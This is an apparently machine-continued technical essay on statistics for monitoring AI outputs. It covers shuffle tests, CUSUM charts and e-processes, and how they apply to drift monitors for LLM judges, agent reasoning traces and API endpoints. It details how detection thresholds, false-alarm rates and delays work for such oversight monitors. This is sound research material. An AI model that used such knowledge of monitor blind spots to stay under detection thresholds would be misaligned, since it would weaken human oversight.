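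Repeated answers matter when the claim is about a single prompt. With three answers per condition, the smallest two-sided p-value a rank test can give is 0.1. With five, a common choice in these audits, the test detected a large difference in only 15% to 19% of Żatuchin's simulations. Detecting it in 80% of them took 15 to 25 answers per condition.

Shuffling cannot fix bad labels either. The brand counts came from a dictionary search. In the answers of two other models, 100 of the 117 matches were the strings "away" and "ember", mostly inside longer words. The corrected version of the paper therefore reports no gender contrast for those models. It also withdraws the first version's contrasts, which came from a synthetic-data generator instead of the study's data.

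### Shuffling within and across questions

Żatuchin's data also show how misleading shuffling across groups can be. In one study, three models answered each of 250 questions five times. Differences between the combinations of model and question account for 84% of the variance in brand counts, measured on a logarithmic scale. If a log lists the five answers to each question in turn, four in five adjacent pairs come from the same question. The lag-1 autocorrelation is then about 0.8 × 0.84, or 0.67, even if no answer influences the next, and comparing the log with versions shuffled across questions would wrongly suggest strong persistence.

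Żatuchin avoids this fault when testing the gift answers for drift. The data set has 15 combinations of prompt and model, with ten answers each. The permutation test swaps early and late answers only within a combination, and gives a p-value of 0.26. A regression on the same answers gave 0.012 when it grouped them by prompt, but 0.17 when it grouped them by combination. Collecting all the answers took 36 minutes, so the permutation result doesn't cover drift over days or weeks.

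In another team's data, ChatGPT had answered politically neutral questions many times under different personas. A regression test for drift flagged 142 of the 180 question-persona combinations, while a test comparing the full distributions of early and late answers flagged none. The regression test fails because its error estimate breaks down when the answers hardly vary. Żatuchin recommends replacing it with a permutation test on the difference between the early and late averages.

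### Eight weeks of an AI social network

In *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked whether word meanings develop among AI agents as they do among people. They compared eight weeks of MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, with 19 years of the Taiwanese message board PTT and eight-week windows from Reddit.

The researchers computed an embedding for each word in each time slice, which is a list of numbers that reflects the words that appear near it. A word's drift is the distance between its embeddings in neighbouring slices. They then randomly reassigned the time slices and recomputed the average drift.

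| | MoltBook | PTT |
|---|---|---|
| Observed drift | 0.2255 | 0.1113 |
| Average after shuffling | 0.1007 | 0.0168 |
| Difference | 0.125 | 0.095 |
| Standard deviation of shuffled values | 0.0052 | 0.0001 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 24 | 988 |

PTT's drift is about 40 times as many standard deviations from its shuffled average as MoltBook's, although the difference between drift and shuffled average is larger for MoltBook. PTT's shuffled values vary less partly because each is an average over 170 pairs of months, compared with seven pairs of weeks for MoltBook. Lin and colleagues don't rank the platforms by these numbers, but a reader easily could. PTT's drift is also larger as a multiple of its shuffled average, but only by a factor of three (6.6 against 2.2).

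The observed drift is also surprisingly higher than the shuffled average. If meanings change gradually, neighbouring slices should be more alike than slices picked at random. If the shuffle only reordered finished slices, the geometry of this distance measure would also limit the ratio to about four, well below PTT's 6.6. The shuffle therefore probably mixed texts from different months, which makes all the slices alike. In that case, the null hypothesis is that people on PTT used words the same way every month for 19 years, which few readers would have believed.

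Lin and colleagues base their central claim on another test. They correlated each word's drift in one step with its drift in the next, for up to 200 of the fastest-drifting words on each platform. The average autocorrelation was 0.62 for PTT, 0.31 for Reddit and 0.17 for MoltBook. A permutation test that shuffled the order of the slices gave p-values below 0.001 for PTT and Reddit but 0.41 for MoltBook. They interpret this as a sign that communities of AI agents accumulate less shared meaning than human ones.

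Eight weekly slices give each word only seven drifts, and therefore six pairs of consecutive drifts. Including more words doesn't make up for having so few weeks, because one unusual week can affect many words. The difference between Reddit and MoltBook has a 95% confidence interval of 0.085 to 0.197, but this interval comes from resampling words, so it doesn't reflect how much the result might vary in a different eight weeks.

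Lin and colleagues tested the effect of series length by cutting the longer series into windows of eight slices. The average autocorrelation fell to 0.04 for PTT and 0.02 for Reddit, both lower than MoltBook's 0.17. They treat the small overlap between the intervals for Reddit and MoltBook as support for their claim, but MoltBook is more persistent than Reddit in this comparison. Reddit's 0.02 is also hard to reconcile with the 0.31 for its main window, which also covers eight weeks. The 0.31 may depend on the choice of window or words.

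Lin and colleagues also test whether MoltBook's age explains its result by comparing it with r/vibecoding, a young human forum. In its first eight weeks, r/vibecoding had an autocorrelation of 0.08 with p below 0.001, which they contrast with MoltBook's p-value of 0.41. But a significant result in one community and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the two differ, and MoltBook's AI agents had the larger autocorrelation.

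The paper also tested 20 sub-communities within MoltBook and found no significant persistence in any of them. Yet 19 of the 20 p-values are below 0.5, and without persistence only about half would be expected to be. The sub-communities share the same weeks, so the 20 results are not independent. A joint test would shuffle the weeks into the same random order for all 20 and use their average autocorrelation.

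The tests support the claim that the order of time slices matters on the human platforms, but don't settle whether it matters on MoltBook. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that only a study over several years could separate the effect of MoltBook being new from the effect of its users being AIs.

### A stricter control than shuffled words

Shuffling the words of a text tests a null hypothesis that nobody believes, and so did the sentence shuffle in the study of reasoning states. Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026) also used a word shuffle in *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, but they added a control that tests a null hypothesis readers might have believed.

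One study examined 28 literary and scientific texts. It replaced each word with its embedding and found the 20 directions along which the embeddings in each text varied most. For each direction, it marked the 5% of words with the highest values and measured the gaps between them. The study's measure of burstiness is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. It is about 0.975 if the marked words occur independently and higher if they cluster. The same measure would work for flagged outputs in an AI log.

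The word shuffle changes only the order of the words, so the 20 directions and the number of marked words stay the same. If the original is burstier than the shuffled copies, related words cluster in it, as expected in any text that has topics.

The second control also contains exactly the same words, arranged so that the sequence of common and rare words has the same long-range correlation as in the original. Such correlations were a serious alternative explanation because earlier research had found them in texts and their cause was unclear. The originals were burstier than both controls in all 560 combinations of text and direction, and the two controls were indistinguishable. Long-range memory in word frequency is therefore not enough to produce the clustering of related words.

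The 560 combinations are not independent, because 20 directions share each text, but the same result in all 28 texts is still strong evidence. The second control matches memory in word frequency but not along the semantic directions, so the result doesn't show that the clustering exceeds what each direction's own autocorrelation would produce. The equivalent for an AI log would be testing a claim about refusals against surrogates that reproduce the autocorrelation of response length.

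Degli Esposti and Montemurro also tested their control for weaknesses. Their analysis drops the most frequent words, and in 22 of the 28 texts this left the control with less long-range memory than the original. They therefore built another version of the control, which they matched to the original after removing the frequent words.

### One shuffle or twenty

Some studies subtract a shuffled baseline from a measurement instead of using it to compute a p-value. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, measured how far back word order helps a language model predict a text. Llama-3.1-8B predicted the same 30-token passage after reading up to 1,024 preceding tokens, either in their real order or shuffled. The measure is how much more the prediction improves with ordered context than with shuffled context as the context grows.

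The baseline was necessary because the model's predictions improved with longer context even on random tokens, and the improvement followed a curve that resembled long-range memory. Shuffled context produced the same improvement, so subtracting it left almost nothing. In real texts from ten collections in several languages, an effect remained after the subtraction, roughly proportional to d^(−α), where d is the distance in tokens and α averaged 1.04.

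The main analysis used one random shuffle for each passage and context length. Barenholtz then repeated it for nine of the collections with 20 shuffles each, using at most 26 documents per collection. The average exponent was again 1.04, but the exponent for French talks fell from 1.43 to 1.16, and the exponent for Finnish prose rose from 0.71 to 0.87. The standard deviation across the nine collections fell from 0.23 to 0.11, so much of the apparent difference between them was noise from the shuffle.

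A single shuffle was therefore enough to estimate the average over many collections, but not to compare one collection with another. It would also not be enough to compare two agents' logs. Averaging 20 independent shuffles reduces the error from shuffling by a factor of about 4.5.

The exponent also depends on how much of the context the researcher shuffles. In another experiment, Barenholtz kept the nearer text in order and shuffled only a distant stretch, averaging over 20 shuffles. The effect then fell faster with distance in all eight collections tested, with an exponent of about 1.3 instead of 1.0. The exponents differ because the main experiment measures the value of a longer ordered history, while this one measures only the value of order within the distant part. An analyst testing whether an agent's early steps affect its later ones also has to choose how much of the history to shuffle.

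### When chance does not mean zero

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed people and GPT models pairs of answers, one written by a person and one by an AI, and asked which was which. They estimated how strongly 12 features, such as length, typos and punctuation, influenced the judges' choices. They then compared these estimates with the features the judges mentioned as reasons.

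Zhao and colleagues measured overlap as the cosine similarity between the absolute values of the two sets of weights, so the score doesn't depend on whether a feature counted for or against AI authorship. It runs from 0 to 1. Because absolute values are never negative, even unrelated sets of weights overlap. For two sets of 12 weights drawn at random from a normal distribution, the average overlap is 0.66. The researchers therefore shuffled the order of the features in one set 10,000 times and used the average overlap as their baseline.

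People who had to pick out GPT-5's answer had an overlap of 0.536, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.59. The p-value against the shuffled average is 0.997, so this overlap is not evidence that people can tell which features guide their choices. Comparing it with zero instead would make it look like clear evidence that they can.

However, the study's p-values account for only the average of the shuffled values, not their spread. The test estimates uncertainty by resampling the pairs of answers, and this uncertainty is small because each comparison has about 1,900 judgements. The spread between shuffles is large because there are only 12 features to rearrange. For random weights, the standard deviation is about 0.12 for overlap and about 0.29 for alignment, a second score that keeps the plus and minus signs.

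When GPT-5 was the judge, the alignment between its explanations and its choices was about 0.30, with a p-value of 0.008. Zhao and colleagues describe this as above chance. It is reliably above the shuffled average, but a random matching of features could plausibly score as high. A permutation test would check this by comparing 0.30 with all the shuffled values.

GPT-5's choices themselves easily meet this stricter standard. The weights behind them had an alignment of 0.92 with the weights that best separated human from AI answers, and randomly matching 12 features would almost never produce an alignment that high.

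## Keeping false alarms down in continuous monitoring

Testing each day's outputs separately at the 5% level creates the same problem as testing 26 basketball players one by one. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Each test is valid, but the 5% applies only to a single test. An operator who investigates whenever any test rejects needs to know the false-alarm rate, which is the share of unchanged streams on which the monitor raises at least one alarm.

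### How false alarms accumulate

Most dashboards track several metrics. With ten independent metrics, 40% of days have at least one false alarm, and about 15 false alarms occur each month. Correlated metrics produce just as many on average, but more of them fall on the same day, so they seem to confirm one another.

Overlapping windows make false alarms cluster in time. Suppose the operator tests the average of the last ten days every day. Consecutive averages share nine days of data, so a false alarm on one day is followed by another the next day about 64% of the time. The false alarms come in stretches that last nearly three days on average and look like regimes on a chart, with long quiet periods in between.

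A threshold that ignores the amount of data can be even worse. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records whose distribution never changed. One detector used the population stability index, which compares histograms and by industry convention raises an alarm above 0.2. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on none with 300 or more, because sampling noise alone can push small batches over the threshold. Singh also says that a correction for multiple tests reduced false alarms from three other detectors, but the counts in the paper's tables are identical with and without it.

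### Correcting across metrics and days

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false alarm equally among the tests. Ten metrics tested daily for 30 days make 300 tests, so each test gets a threshold of 0.05/300, or 0.00017. The chance of any false alarm is then at most 5%, however the tests depend on one another. The correction reduces power, so a change must be 4.4 standard errors in size to have an 80% chance of being detected in a single test, compared with 2.5 without the correction.

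A monitor with no end date has no fixed number of tests, so the operator can't set each day's threshold by dividing 0.05 by that number. The operator can instead use a threshold of 0.05/(t(t + 1)) on day t, because these thresholds add up to 0.05 over all days. The threshold falls to about 0.00005 by day 30 and keeps falling, so a late change is harder to detect than an early one.

Bonferroni is wasteful when metrics are strongly correlated, since ten near-copies of one metric need hardly any correction. The permutation distribution of the maximum statistic adapts to this:

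1. Choose a statistic for every metric and day, such as how many standard errors the day's average lies above the overall average.
2. Shuffle the sessions across days, moving all the metrics of a session together.
3. Recompute all the statistics and record only the largest.
4. Repeat many times, and set the alarm threshold at the value that 5% of these maxima exceed.

For ten metrics on a single day, this gives a threshold of 1.64 standard errors if the metrics are identical and 2.57 if they are unrelated. Bonferroni gives 2.58 in both cases. The permutation test suits a period that has finished or has a fixed length. As in any such test, the analyst has to restrict the shuffles if the metrics follow a pattern such as a weekly cycle.

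### Cumulative-sum charts

Separate daily tests ignore evidence from previous days. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds it up. For each output, the analyst computes the likelihood ratio L, which is the probability of that output after the suspected change divided by its probability before. Suppose 10% of outputs are normally flagged and the operator wants to notice a rise to 20%. A flagged output then has L = 0.2/0.1 = 2, and an unflagged one has L = 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give the update rule as

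Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

The chart raises an alarm when M reaches a threshold. Whenever M falls below 1, the maximum resets it to 1, so a long quiet period cannot hide a later change. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, hence the name CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The related Shiryaev–Roberts procedure uses Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), which adds up the evidence for every possible starting point of the change.

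The usual measure of false alarms for these charts is the average run length, the mean number of outputs before an alarm when nothing has changed. A threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000. If the flag rate rises to 20%, log M grows by about 0.044 per output and has to reach log 1,000, or 6.9, so the alarm comes after about 155 outputs. If the rate rises to 40%, the alarm comes after about 33.

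Shin and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as the reciprocal of the average run length, which is not the definition used here. A chart with an average run length of exactly 1,000 raises a false alarm on roughly 63% of unchanged streams within the first 1,000 outputs, and eventually on practically all of them.

The method also extends to bounded scores whose distribution is unknown, such as the Cleveland Cavaliers' point difference in each basketball game. With the average run length before a false alarm set to at least 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons, the procedure detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned.

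### E-processes

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that lets the operator stop and act at any time. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, define it as a process that is never negative and whose expected value under the null is at most one, whatever rule the analyst uses to decide when to stop. The simplest example is the CUSUM rule without the restart:

Wₙ = Lₙ × Wₙ₋₁, starting from W₀ = 1

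W is like the wealth of a gambler who bets against the null. If the flag rate is still 10%, the expected value of L is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 1, so each bet is fair. If the gambler stops when W reaches 20, the expected wealth on stopping is at least 20 times the probability of reaching 20. Fair bets cannot raise the expected wealth above 1, so that probability is at most 1/20. By the same argument, known as Ville's inequality, raising an alarm when W reaches 1/α keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α, even if the stream never ends and the operator checks after every output.

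The drawback is a slower response. In a stream with a constant 10% flag rate, log W falls to about −37 after 1,000 outputs. If the rate then rises to 20%, W needs about 890 more outputs to reach 20, compared with about 155 for the CUSUM chart above. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also notes that methods that control the chance of any false alarm, rather than the average run length, often take longer to detect a change.

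Adjusting the bets reduces this loss. For a score g between 0 and 1 with a known baseline mean q, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙ(q − gₙ))

The size of the bet, λₙ, depends only on earlier scores. Wealth grows when scores fall below the baseline, and a second process with the sign reversed grows when they rise above it. If the scores stay near q, the bets are small and reduce wealth only slightly.

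The scores don't have to be independent, but the expected value of the next score must be q given everything that came before. Scores with short memory violate this, because after one low score the next is likely to be low too. Bets on ordinary persistence can then win and cause false alarms. For such logs, the analyst has to build the memory into the null, for example by betting on a short-memory model's prediction errors.

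The analyst may instead want to monitor persistence itself. Ramdas and colleagues built an e-process that tests whether a sequence of two labels is exchangeable, with Markov chains as the alternative. It works like a shuffle test that can be updated with each new observation. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) and *WATCH* (2025) instead rank each new observation by how unusual it is compared with those before it, and bet on the ranks. If the observations are exchangeable, the ranks are evenly spread and no betting strategy makes money on average. Like a shuffle test on a long log, these tests can eventually reject exchangeability because of an ordinary daily cycle.

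### Three monitors on the same streams

Li compared an e-process with two older methods for monitoring a model judge, whose scoring can change when its provider updates it. At every fifth position in a stream of 1,200 items, the judge scored an item chosen at random from a set of 200 with fixed human labels. Each method tracked the gap between the judge's score and the human label.

In the streams with a change, it came at item 300. One was a real update from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored slightly more leniently. Another was a stricter scoring prompt, and the third was an artificial drop of 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale. Li ran each condition 60 times on two data sets, one of assistant answers and one of summaries.

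The rolling z-test, which Li describes as standard industry practice, compared recent scores with the baseline at the 5% level after every new observation. Li set the threshold for the Page–Hinkley detector, a relative of CUSUM, on 60 separate unchanged streams, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%. The e-process had the same 10% limit but didn't need separate streams to set its threshold.

| Data and monitor | False-alarm rate | Lenient judge detected | Strict judge detected | Artificial drop detected |
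|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers, z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Answers, Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% | 100% |
| Answers, e-process | 3% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Summaries, z-test | 67% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Summaries, Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Summaries, e-process | 3% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

The z-test's detection rates contain almost no information. On the answers, it raised an alarm before the change at item 300 in 16 of 60 streams, and the other 44 make up the 73% detection rate in the table. But an alarm after item 300 would have been likely even without the change. If 75% of unchanged streams raise an alarm by item 1,200 and 27% do so by item 300, then about two-thirds of those with no alarm by item 300 raise one later.

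The e-process raised false alarms on 2 of 60 streams in each data set. With so few streams, the true rate could be as high as about 10%, which is also the limit the theory guarantees. The e-process was slow to detect the lenient judge, with a median delay of 498 items on the answers, or about 100 of the judge's scores on the labelled items. The artificial drop took 120 items to detect. These streams suit an e-process unusually well because the labelled items are chosen at random, so an unchanged judge has the same expected gap every time, whatever came before.

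### A null built from samples of the wrong size

The correct update rule doesn't help if the threshold is based on the wrong null distribution. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) simulated a monitor for the reasoning of AI agents. The monitor turns each reasoning trace into an embedding of 128 numbers and averages the embeddings of 500 approved traces to form a baseline. It measures drift as one minus the cosine similarity between this baseline and the average embedding of the latest 100 traces.

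A common way to set the threshold is to split the 500 approved traces into random halves many times, measure the drift between the halves each time, and take the 95th percentile. When Narayanan and Nagaraj did this for their highest-risk agents, about 90% of normal windows exceeded the threshold, instead of the expected 5%.

The cause is sample size. The noise variance in a comparison of two averages is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, which is 0.008 for two halves of 250 but 0.012 for 500 traces against 100. A threshold set from the halves is therefore a third too low. With 128 dimensions, the drift measure varies so little from one normal window to the next that nearly all of them exceed this threshold.

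The correction is a matched bootstrap:

1. Draw 500 traces with replacement from the approved set and average them.
2. Independently draw 100 traces with replacement from the same set and average them.
3. Record the drift between the two averages.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and use the 95th percentile as the threshold.

The same mistake had the opposite effect for the lowest-risk agents, whose baseline had only 50 traces. Comparing halves of 25 traces is much noisier than comparing 50 with 100, so the threshold was 0.126 when it should have been about 0.052, and the monitor understated the drift of an agent that had changed. With matched thresholds, all ten normal agents stayed within bounds and all seven altered agents exceeded them by a factor of at least 3.3. This test was easy because it used artificial embeddings, independent traces and a large change. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that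 their null can be too optimistic for autocorrelated traces, and suggest resampling blocks of traces.

The 5% here is also a rate per window, so 100 windows will produce about five false flags for a typical agent. Some agents will get far more than others, because each agent keeps one baseline in use and any error in it affects every window. The bootstrap doesn't reflect this, since it draws a new baseline every time. With 50 baseline traces and windows of 100 traces, two-thirds of the noise comes from the baseline.

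### Fingerprinting a model endpoint

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that checks whether the model behind an API has changed. Every few hours, it sends the same fixed prompts, 800 requests in all, and stores the responses as a "fingerprint". According to the published conference version, it uses only the first token of each response, converted to an embedding.

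To compare two fingerprints, the system computes the energy distance for each prompt and adds up the results:

energy distance = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖

Here X and X′ are random responses from one fingerprint, Y and Y′ are random responses from the other, and E is the average. The distance is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. To compute the p-value, the system pools the responses to each prompt, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the total distance. This is a restricted permutation test, so differences between prompts do not affect it.

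The system compares each new fingerprint with a baseline, initially the first fingerprint. It converts the p-value from each comparison into an e-value, a measure of evidence whose expected value under the null is at most one, and then combines the e-values. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), the standard textbook, calls a function that converts p-values into e-values a calibrator. A common one is e = 1/(2√p), which turns p = 0.01 into 5 and p = 0.5 into 0.7. When the combined evidence passes a threshold, the system records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

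Two details could produce false alarms. First, Leshin and colleagues compute the p-value as the share of shuffled copies at least as extreme as the data. This share can be zero, in which case a calibrator like the one above would give infinite evidence from a single comparison. Second, the comparisons share a baseline. If all fingerprints have the same size, half the noise in each comparison comes from the baseline, so an unlucky baseline makes every later p-value smaller. Multiplying e-values is valid only if each has an expected value of at most one given the earlier ones, and a shared baseline breaks this condition. The paper does not specify how the system combines the comparisons.

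In hourly tests on a local model, the system detected a new model family, a new version, different inference software and lower numerical precision at the first fingerprint after each change. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature, the setting that controls the randomness of the output, from 0.7 to 0.6. Leshin and colleagues report no false positives, but they made each change after only a few fingerprints, too few to measure a low false-alarm rate.

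In December 2025, the system flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts models, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware providers. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every fingerprint of one model triggered a change event in November 2025. Routing requests to different machines could produce this pattern without any lasting change, because the mix of machines would differ between fingerprints. The null hypothesis would then be false from the start, and a better one would allow for the usual variation between fingerprints.

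### When the reference period is already declining

Xie recommends choosing the alarm threshold under a reference regime, which requires a period when the system was stable. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) shows that such a period can be hard to find.

In the first of two studies, three models attempted 48 maths problems whose details arrived over several turns. Keeping a model's own earlier replies in the context lowered the final success rate by 21 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 29 for Mistral-7B. Şenol then replayed the finished sessions as streams that switched from contexts without these replies to contexts with them. Şenol set the alarm thresholds using 2,000 shuffled streams, limiting false alarms to 5% across all the monitored metrics, and checked them on 2,000 others. The best configuration detected the switch only 6.7% of the time,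 barely above the 5% limit for false alarms.

These thresholds were sound, so the tests failed because they lacked statistical power. The streams were short, and some of the metrics moved in the wrong direction. After the switch, GPT-4o-mini's replies became more coherent and more similar to one another, although accuracy was lower.

In the second study, models answered a question at each turn of 100-turn dialogues about, for example, a budget or a warehouse. Şenol intended the dialogues with constant difficulty to serve as the unchanged streams for setting thresholds. But even in these dialogues, accuracy fell as the history grew, from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, so the streams were not unchanged. For accuracy, most configurations had no threshold that kept false alarms at 5%. The other metrics detected at most 11% of the planned changes in difficulty within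 33 turns.

Replacing the history with a correct summary of the current state removed the decline. A CUSUM monitor that Şenol had developed on GPT-4o-mini still detected only 6 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. It needed 20 turns to fill its window and ignored the next 20 values, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40. Some changes came as early as turn 34. A revised version without this delay detected 14 of the 18 changes for Llama but raised alarms on 3 of 12 unchanged dialogues.

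Averaging the reference streams turn by turn would have revealed the decline, because it occurred at about the same point in every dialogue. For a single long log, the analyst can test the reference period for a trend before using it, or take the reference from fixed prompts run on a known model version.

A reference period can also be stable but too short. If the true flag rate is 10%, an estimate from 200 outputs is typically off by about two percentage points. If the estimate is 8%, an e-process that bets well against that baseline will reach 20 after about 1,200 outputs, even though the system has not changed. Li's main monitor, which tracks the quality of the product, avoids this by allowing the average score to fall 0.05 below its estimated baseline before a drop counts against the null. The monitor therefore misses real declines smaller than this allowance.

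### Missed changes against false alarms

Şenol gives a formula for the smallest drop in accuracy that a monitor can detect. If it averages W turns in each of m dialogues, the drop must be at least

δ = (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁)/√(mW)

where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the drop, α is the chance of a false alarm at one look, β is here the power, and z is the corresponding point of the normal distribution. The table assumes 80% accuracy before the drop, a window of 20 turns, 80% power and a total false-alarm limit of 5%.

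| Dialogues averaged | Smallest detectable drop, one look | Smallest detectable drop, 67 looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 points | 38 points |
| 6 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 18 | 5 points | 9 points |

The changes in difficulty lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 points, which was too little to detect reliably from one dialogue when the data are tested repeatedly. The formula assumes independent answers, and persistence increases the drop needed for detection.

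Pooling dialogues helps if a change affects all of them, but it can hide a change that affects only a few. In one of Li's experiments, quality fell slightly in a single topic. Separate monitors for each topic detected the drop, but a monitor that pooled all topics never did. Running more monitors requires a higher alarm threshold. With a 10% false-alarm limit, going from five e-processes to 30 raises the threshold from 50 to 300, but because evidence multiplies, reaching the higher threshold takes only about 1.5 times as much data.

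Detection can still be slow when a monitor is allowed more false alarms. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) allowed a false-alarm rate of 15% when monitoring a question-answering model. The questions became harder from step 200, and the model's error risk passed the permitted level at step 280. The two monitors raised alarms at about steps 500 and 530.

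Estimating the alarm threshold from past sessions can make detection somewhat faster than using 1/α, which is often stricter than necessary. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes this option for a monitor that scores each step of a model's work. The monitor gains power, but an unlucky set of past sessions can push its false-alarm rate above the limit.

Checking that limit takes more unchanged streams than most teams have. If a monitor runs on n unchanged streams and raises no alarms, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Şenol calculates that this bound is 78% for two streams and 22% for 12. Bringing it below 5% takes 59 streams with no alarms.

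The right balance also depends on what an alarm triggers. Narayanan and Nagaraj use two thresholds. If a window's drift is just above the first, a person reads a sample of recent traces. The agent goes offline only if the drift exceeds 1.5 times that threshold, or if a flag stays open past a deadline of 2 to 14 days, depending on the agent's risk. A false alarm every week or two is acceptable if someone only has to read twenty transcripts, but not if it shuts down a service.

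## Finding what causes persistence that is real

Rejecting a well-chosen null shows that the order of the outputs matters, but not why. Hard tasks may have arrived together, as when a team spends a week on one difficult migration. An error left in the agent's context may have made the next error more likely. The operator may have changed the software around the model, or the provider may have changed how it serves the model. The judge that scores the outputs may have become stricter. Or the model may have entered a lasting internal state, such as a tendency to cut corners on whatever task comes next.

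A deployed model's weights normally stay the same from one request to the next, so the model carries over only what the surrounding system puts in the context, such as conversation history or stored notes. The internal state that people usually mean by a model's "bad phase" could therefore explain a bad session, but not a bad week across thousands of separate conversations that share no notes.

### State dependence and stable differences

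Economists have the same problem with employment. People who had a job last year are more likely to have one this year. Having a job may itself help, for example by keeping skills up to date, or some people may be more employable every year. In 1981, the economist James Heckman distinguished state dependence, in which an outcome itself changes the probability of later outcomes, from spurious state dependence, in which stable differences between people produce the same pattern.

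Bartolucci and Nigro point out in *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models allowing for state dependence* that the two causes of persistence can call for different policies. A programme that gives people a year of work improves their later prospects only if there is state dependence. Likewise, deleting an error from an agent's context prevents later errors only if the error was causing them.

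The standard model, called a dynamic logit, gives each person or session i its own baseline:

log-odds of a flag at output t = αᵢ + γyₜ₋₁

Here yₜ₋₁ is 1 if the previous output was flagged and 0 if not. The baseline αᵢ sets the session's usual flag rate, and γ measures state dependence. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a flag on one output multiplies the odds of a flag on the next by e^γ.

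If an analyst gives every session the same baseline, differences between sessions show up in the estimate of γ. In the earlier example of an equal mix of sessions with flag rates of 2% and 18%, the true γ is zero, but in the pooled log the flag rate is 16.4% after a flagged output and 9.3% after an unflagged one. This gives an odds ratio of 1.9 and an estimated γ of about 0.65.

The error can be large in real data. In *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects*, Dobronyi, Gu and colleagues (2021) analysed the employment of 5,097 people in a US survey from 2007 to 2010, counting anyone who worked more than 1,000 hours in a year as employed. With one baseline for everybody, they estimated γ at 3.11. When they allowed the baseline to differ between people, the estimate fell to 1.63 (95% interval 1.16 to 2.33). Ignoring the differences therefore roughly doubled the apparent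 state dependence. Under the first estimate, working last year multiplies the odds of working this year by about 22, compared with about 5 under the second.

Estimating a separate baseline for each person from that person's own record fails when the records are short. In the same survey, this method gave a γ of −0.68, which would mean that having a job made people less likely to have one the next year. Three outcomes per person are too few to estimate a baseline, and the resulting error biases γ downwards, much as short sessions bias the autocorrelation.

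Bartolucci and Nigro describe a way round this, which they credit to Chamberlain (1985). It compares two patterns that four consecutive outputs from one session can form, 1 1 0 0 and 1 0 1 0. Both contain two flags, begin with a flag and end without one, so the session's baseline affects them equally. They differ only in whether the flags are adjacent, and under the model the first pattern is e^γ times as probable as the second. The same ratio holds between 0 0 1 1 and 0 1 0 1. If a log contains 90 of these stretches with adjacent flags and 60 with separated ones, the estimated odds ratio e^γ is 90/60, or 1.5, however much baselines differ between sessions.

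This comparison discards most of the data. With a 10% flag rate and independent outputs, only about 3% of four-output stretches have one of these patterns. The comparison also assumes that the baseline stays constant over the four outputs, which is false during a short batch of hard tasks.

Past outputs can also change what the model receives next. A user who gets a broken program may reply with an error message and a harder request. Shin (2026) calls this feedback in *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, and proves that, for a common form of it, comparisons of this kind cannot separate the effects without further assumptions, however long the record is. An experiment avoids this problem because the researcher decides what the model sees.

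### An experiment on self-conditioning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's own mistakes make its later mistakes more likely. The prompt contained a dictionary that assigned each word a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers marked a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even when that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later answers count as mistakes.

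They then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, and chose what share of them were wrong. In an ordinary log, a history full of errors may mean that the model was unreliable from the start or that the tasks were hard. Neither explanation applies here, because the researchers set the error rate themselves. They also compared accuracy at the same turn, which rules out context length as the cause of any difference.

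Length alone reduced accuracy, which was lower at turn 100 than at the start even with a fully correct history. But accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. The effect of length was smaller in larger models, but the effect of errors was not. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but still got worse as the history contained more mistakes.

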